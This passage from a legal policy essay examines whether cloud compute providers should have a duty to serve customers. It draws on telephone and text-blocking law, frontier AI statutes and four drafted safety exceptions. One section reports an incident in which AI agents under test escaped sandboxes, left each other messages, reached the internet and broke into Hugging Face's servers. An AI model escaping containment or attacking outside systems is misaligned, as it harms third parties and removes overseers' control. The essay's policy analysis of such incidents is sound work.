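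The Ninth Circuit held that Mountain Bell's disconnection of Carlin under threat violated the First Amendment, because the state was in effect acting through the company and no court had found the messages unlawful. But the court held that Mountain Bell could refuse even lawful messages under its later policy if this was its own business judgement and the state did not force it to.

The Carlin decision seems to conflict with a telephone company's duty to carry whatever its customers say. The court avoided this conflict by comparing the recorded-message service to a small radio station, since one recording could reach thousands of callers. It did not suggest that Mountain Bell could listen to private conversations and disconnect people who talked about sex, so Carlin is a weak precedent for refusing lawful uses of an ordinary carriage service.

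The distinction between pressure and free choice is also hard to apply. Mountain Bell adopted its policy soon after a prosecutor had threatened it, and was almost certainly still aware of the threat. A company in that position has good reason to call its decision voluntary, which leaves the customer to prove otherwise.

Two years later, in Sable Communications v. FCC, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on indecent telephone messages but upheld the ban on obscene ones. Congress could protect children from indecent messages, but it had to use less restrictive means than banning the messages for adults too.

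### Blocking calls that nobody wants

For many years the FCC generally told telephone companies not to block calls. A telephone network is most useful if every call goes through, and a company allowed to block calls might block a competitor's customers. Cheap automated calling changed this. Congress had restricted automated calls in 1991 and let people sue callers who broke the rules, but Sitaraman finds that lawsuits did not control the problem. Many callers were abroad or used false numbers to hide their identity.

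In 2017 the FCC let phone companies block calls whose caller ID showed certain numbers that could not be genuine, such as unassigned numbers. In 2019 it let them use software to block unwanted calls by default if customers could opt out. That year Congress also told the FCC to create a "safe harbour" that protects companies from liability if they block a lawful call by mistake.

The FCC's 2020 rules distinguish between calls that are unwanted and calls that are probably illegal. A company that uses reasonable software to block unwanted calls must let customers opt out to qualify for the rules' legal protection. It may block calls throughout its network without offering a choice only if it reasonably judges them highly likely to be illegal. People must oversee this network-wide blocking, and the company must stop once it knows that the calls are probably lawful. Both kinds of blocking must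 be neutral between competitors, so a company cannot use suspected spam as an excuse to block a rival's calls.

Mistaken blocking mainly harms people who want to make or receive lawful calls. A pharmacy that calls hundreds of patients about their prescriptions can look much like a fraudster, and a patient may never learn that a call was blocked. The FCC therefore requires companies that block calls to offer a free way to complain and to respond to complaints within 24 hours. They may not block calls to 911, and must make all reasonable efforts to let calls from emergency services through. In February 2025 the FCC also required companies to send callers a standard signal when software blocks their calls.

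Some blocking is now compulsory. The February 2025 order requires every company that carries a call within the United States to block calls from certain numbers that should never be used to make them, including numbers that a bank or government agency uses only for incoming calls. Wrongful blocking is unlikely here because the owner of the number has usually asked for the block. Deciding whether a pattern of calls is fraudulent takes more judgement, and in those cases the FCC mostly allows companies to block calls and protects them from liability, rather than requiring them to block.

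The FCC can also allow other phone companies to block a carrier that lets illegal calls through. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. The FCC ordered Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, to stop carrying such traffic and warned that other companies could block all of Lingo's calls if it did not. Lingo later paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers' identities more carefully.

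In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 voice providers from a register of companies that had certified their efforts against illegal calls. Other providers could no longer accept calls directly from them. Sitaraman thinks this kind of ban on a whole business needs particular care, because the provider's lawful customers lose service too. However, the FCC had first warned the companies to correct their filings. Because the order applied to all other providers, a removed company also couldn't move its calls to the least careful competitor.

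Blocking has helped but hasn't ended the problem. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion automated calls in 2024, although that total includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. Illegal callers can keep changing numbers and providers, which makes them harder to block than an honest business that keeps its number.

### Keeping text messages outside carriage

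The FCC gave mobile companies even more freedom over text messages. In December 2018 it voted three to one to class texting as an information service, which exempted it from common carrier duties. A mobile network stores a text until the recipient's phone is ready to receive it, and the FCC thought this made texting more like email than a telephone call. It also feared that common carrier duties would let senders of bulk messages insist on delivery. It estimated that spam made up about 2.8% of texts but more than half of all email, and gave mobile companies' filters much of the credit for the lower rate.

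The decision rejected a request from Twilio, a company that sends texts for other businesses, to make texting a common carrier service. An earlier dispute shows why some customers wanted that protection. In 2007 Verizon refused to give the abortion-rights group NARAL a short number for text alerts, calling the subject controversial. The alerts were not spam, because they would have gone only to supporters who signed up for them. Verizon reversed its refusal a day after the *New York Times* reported it.

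Jessica Rosenworcel, the commissioner who voted against the 2018 ruling, argued that it gave consumers no new way to stop unwanted texts while letting companies block lawful messages because of their content. Her objection is legally sound, because carrier duties had never required companies to deliver every unlawful message. The FCC could have kept texting under common carriage and added a safe harbour for blocking spam, as it did for calls. Instead, it removed the duty altogether, which left senders dependent on each company's policy and the threat of bad publicity.

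Spam kept growing despite the wider freedom. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted texts rose from about 5,700 in 2019 to 18,900 in 2022, although people may also have become more willing to complain. In 2023 the FCC ordered mobile companies to block texts that appeared to come from numbers that could not be genuine. Later that year it required them to block texts from any number it had told them was sending suspected illegal messages.

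## Duties to serve with a safety exception, tested on cases

Supporters of a duty to serve generally want it to cover only lawful customers. That limit works for dangerous rail cargo because safety agencies decided long ago how shippers must pack it and how railways must move it. But the law so far demands little of an AI developer before it starts to train a model, so a provider that had to accept every lawful customer would have to accept any dangerous project that no law forbids.

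### What the law leaves lawful

The European Union and three American states now regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

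| Law | In force | Before or during a large training run | At or before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Test the model and reduce serious risks |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Follow the developer's own published safety framework | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments |
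| New York | 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement and follow the developer's own framework | Publish a similar report |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | File a disclosure statement and, from 2028, follow the developer's own framework | Publish a similar report |

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence or pass a safety test before training. The EU requires testing, but its Act largely exempts research and development on a model that has not reached the market. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer would break the law by skipping tests that its framework promised, but it may drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

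Illinois comes closest to requiring a licence. From 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but nothing about the model's dangers. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is small compared with a training run on 60,000 chips that costs about $2.9 million a day at $2 per chip per hour.

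The thresholds leave other gaps. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue is not a "large" developer, so it could train an enormous model without any safety framework, though it would still have to publish basic facts at release and report serious incidents. The start-up that wants to model virus mutations on 64 chips would use far too little computation to come under the state laws. California's legislators wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need more legislation.

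CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored companies' own practice became law. Congress has not gone further. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a Senate bill that would require testing before deployment, but not before training. Mollenkamp reported in June that President Trump had signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new models. Another draft bill would freeze state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's own rules for frontier models closely track the states', as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so it would leave much the same conduct lawful.

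Lawfulness is therefore a poor test of danger. A provider could turn away a large developer that forgot to file its form in Illinois, because the omission would make it an unlawful customer. The provider would still have to serve a developer that had filed every form but tested nothing, since that developer would be lawful.

### Four ways to write the exception

A legislature could close some of this gap by adding a safety exception to the duty. The four versions below are simplified for comparison. No legislature has adopted any of them for cloud compute, although the first three borrow from the law on communication lines used for gambling, airline passengers and dangerous rail cargo. In all four, the customer must pay, and a provider that has no spare capacity may refuse service.

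- **Order only.** The provider may refuse or cut off a customer only when an official with statutory power orders it to.
- **Reasonable belief.** The provider may refuse if it reasonably believes that the customer's use would seriously endanger people or other computers. It must record its evidence at the time. A regulator or court can review the decision, and the provider has to justify it, whereas an airline passenger has to prove that the airline acted arbitrarily.
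- **Listed grounds.** A regulator publishes a list of grounds for refusal, and the provider may use no others. Suppose that the list includes attacks on other computers and failure to verify identity for large orders.
- **On-demand only.** The provider must sell standard machines at the list price to anyone who follows reasonable published rules that apply to everyone. It may choose its customers freely for connected clusters of more than, say, 1,000 chips.

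The results in the next table are inferences from these definitions, not rulings by any court.

| Customer | Order only | Reasonable belief | Listed grounds | On-demand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI laboratory | Must serve | Must serve, unless the provider can show a real danger | Must serve, unless a listed ground applies | May refuse a cluster |
| Lawful but unpopular publisher | Must serve | Must serve, if "danger" excludes offensive speech | Must serve | Must serve, if it follows the general rules |
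| Developer of a very large, untested model | Must serve | Unclear | Must serve, until the regulator lists untested runs | May refuse |
| Customer that will not verify its identity | Must serve | May refuse a large order, probably not a small one | May refuse a large order | May refuse, if everyone must verify |
| Customer whose agents are attacking outsiders | Must serve until an order arrives | May suspend at once | May suspend at once | May suspend at once |
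| Any customer when the provider is full | May make it wait | May make it wait | May make it wait | May make it wait |

### The developer that skips safety tests

Because a model can't be tested before it exists, a careful developer tests earlier or smaller models before a large run, examines the new model at intervals during training, and decides in advance which results would make it stop. The untested run in the table is one whose developer plans none of these steps.

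Heim and colleagues think that providers currently need access to a developer's code and data to verify whether it ran a particular evaluation. Without that access, the provider would have to ask the developer for its test plan, and it might treat a refusal as evidence of danger.

The developer could argue that this does not make the provider's belief reasonable, because several legislatures had considered the dangers of frontier models and chosen not to require tests before training. A rail carrier that thinks the safety standards are too weak has to raise this with the agencies that wrote them. The provider could reply that those agencies had set detailed standards for the cargo, whereas no agency has set a standard for a training run. It could also quote the findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), according to which safety depends partly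 on developers "taking due care". That wording implies that a developer can follow the statute and still be careless.

The provider has the stronger argument if it asks for something modest, such as a written test plan or an outside examination halfway through the run, but not if it refuses outright because it thinks models of this size are too dangerous to build. The legislatures plainly allowed companies to build them.

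Under the listed-grounds version, a regulator would settle the question in advance, but it may not know enough to do so. New York has put an office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of its frontier AI law, and Illinois has chosen its emergency-management agency. The first knows about identity checks and the second about incident reports, but neither has had much reason to study how a model learns to help with a biological weapon.

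A regulator can hire that knowledge. Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditors must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditors check whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

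The list would also need frequent revision. Illinois's agency does not have to publish its first report on recommended changes until January 2029, and developers will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

Under the on-demand-only version, the question doesn't arise for large clusters, because the provider may refuse the developer without giving a reason. But the virus start-up's 64 chips fall well below the 1,000-chip limit, so the provider would have to serve that project unless one of its general rules covered dangerous biology.

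### When a customer's agents attack other companies

A customer's AI agents have already attacked an outside company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud meant to keep agents off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 9 July an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company, and gained a base for later attacks. The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within a day they had reached several of its clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July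 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an internal security alert and made the connection a day later.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed warning signs for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what was happening. Most of this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis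 from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7–13 July.

Suppose a cloud provider with a duty to serve had owned the machines. Under the order-only version, no official could have named a customer in an order until nine days after the break-in began. This problem is separate from the usual worry that officials are slow, since it would have arisen even if an official could issue an order within an hour.

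A provider doesn't need to know who is behind an attack to stop it. If Hugging Face had complained about traffic from a particular machine, the provider could have shut down that machine within minutes. The other three versions would allow this, and Heim and colleagues give a similar example in which a provider disables an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. But none of the four versions makes a provider watch for attacks, so the power would have been useless until somebody noticed the attack and traced it to the provider.

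The incident also shows why an exception should depend on what the machines are doing rather than on whether the customer is guilty. OpenAI says no human directed the intrusion. The main American computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, so OpenAI may not have committed a crime. A provider that could cut off only unlawful customers might have had to leave the agents running.

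A suspension can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When OpenAI found the problem, it stopped the evaluation runs, and its products kept working. A provider that closed OpenAI's whole account would have cut off everyone who relied on those products. Modal's customer was in a worse position, because its application had become a base for attacks through no fault of the customer. Modal would have had good reason to suspend the application, and equally good reason to restore it once the owner had repaired it. A sensible rule would let a provider stop a dangerous job immediately but require more evidence before it closed the account.

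Officials might never have heard about such an incident from the developer. New York will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at immediate risk. The definition covers deaths and injuries, harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Hugging Face lost some private data and credentials, but there were no reported injuries. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they used "deceptive techniques" and whether a catastrophe became more likely. Illinois uses almost the same definition, so an order-only rule that depended on either state's reports could miss a serious attack.

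### Rivals and unpopular publishers

The reasonable-belief version poses the greatest risk to a rival AI laboratory. Frontier models do have dangerous capabilities, so a provider that wanted to hold the rival back could nearly always find something worrying in its project. Reviewers could ask whether the provider's own laboratory met the same standard.

This comparison doesn't reveal every pretext. A provider could choose a standard that its own laboratory already met, or make a sincere judgement that also suited its business. A legislature could respond by requiring a provider that competed with the customer, or owned part of a competitor, to get a regulator's approval before refusing the customer for more than a few days. The provider could still pause a dangerous job for those few days without approval.

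Even a successful challenge may come too late. Ramzanali's draft bill would let a rejected customer ask a court to restore service while its case continued, if the customer posted a bond in case the order proved mistaken. That would help a rival that would otherwise lose months of service. But the bond would protect only the provider, not members of the public who might be harmed if the provider had been right about the danger.

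The on-demand-only version does not protect the rival where it matters, because it leaves out large training clusters. A provider could also narrow its duty by selling its newest chips only in large clusters.

These results are almost reversed for the unpopular publisher. A website runs well on ordinary machines, so the on-demand-only duty covers it completely. But the provider could still exclude the publisher by writing a general rule, such as a ban on all political websites, that treats every customer alike. The definition above therefore requires rules to be reasonable as well as general.

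A safety exception that lets providers refuse service based on a reasonable belief of danger protects publishers only if the statute defines danger narrowly. When Amazon dropped Parler, it called the site a risk to public safety. A provider could say the same of any publisher whose readers might turn violent. In the United States, the First Amendment would restrain an official who ordered a provider to drop a lawful publisher, or a regulator that listed offensive speech as grounds for refusing service, but not a private company that acted on its own belief.

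### Customers who hide their identity, and providers who claim to be full

American law does not yet require cloud customers to identify themselves, so a customer can lawfully stay anonymous. Under the order-only version, a provider would have to rent 60,000 chips to such a customer. That is hard to defend. A company might want to keep a training run secret from competitors, but it has little honest reason to hide its identity from its supplier.

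Someone who rents one machine for a blog may have a very good reason to stay anonymous. A dissident, for example, could be in danger if the provider kept records that a government might obtain. Anonymity alone is also weak evidence that such a small customer is dangerous. A reasonable-belief rule would therefore probably let a provider refuse an anonymous customer who wants a cluster, but not the blogger. A listed ground could set the dividing line at a fixed amount of computing. The on-demand-only version is harsher on the blogger, because requiring all customers to prove their identity is a general rule and arguably a reasonable one.

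The state laws could make it easier to check the biggest customers. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a provider could quickly see whether a company was listed. The provider would still have to confirm that the person placing the order worked for that company.

No law can make a provider rent out chips it doesn't have, so the provider in the last row of the table could refuse. But a lack of capacity is also the easiest excuse for a refusal. A provider that needed evidence to refuse a customer on safety grounds, or wasn't allowed to refuse on those grounds at all, would be tempted to say it was full. This would hide safety concerns from the regulator, whether honest or dishonest. Providers would therefore have to keep records of their queue and free capacity that an inspector could check, and follow one of the rationing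 rules that electricity companies already use.

### Refusing too many customers for fear of liability

All four versions assume that the provider wants to keep customers. That changes if the law also makes the provider pay for harm its customers cause.

Suppose that a provider makes a profit of $5,000 when it rents 64 chips to a start-up and $50 million when it rents a large cluster to a laboratory, and that it would have to pay $1 billion if either customer's model caused a disaster. On average, the provider would lose money on the start-up if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 200,000, but on the laboratory only if the chance were above 1 in 20. Liability would therefore make the provider extremely cautious about small customers while still accepting a laboratory that was thousands of times more likely to cause a disaster.

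Damages for wrongful refusal would do little to correct this. If the refusal cost the start-up $10,000 and it could recover three times that amount, as in Ramzanali's draft, the provider would still save money by refusing whenever the chance of disaster was above about 1 in 29,000.

The reasonable-belief version is the most exposed to this problem, because a frightened provider can usually describe its fear as a belief. An order-only rule could avoid it by protecting providers from liability if they had received no order, but they would then have little reason to report their suspicions. Under a listed-grounds rule, a legislature could protect providers that checked the list properly and accepted customers to whom no ground applied. Providers would still be liable if they ignored an attack or skipped an identity check, because they can see and prevent those failures.
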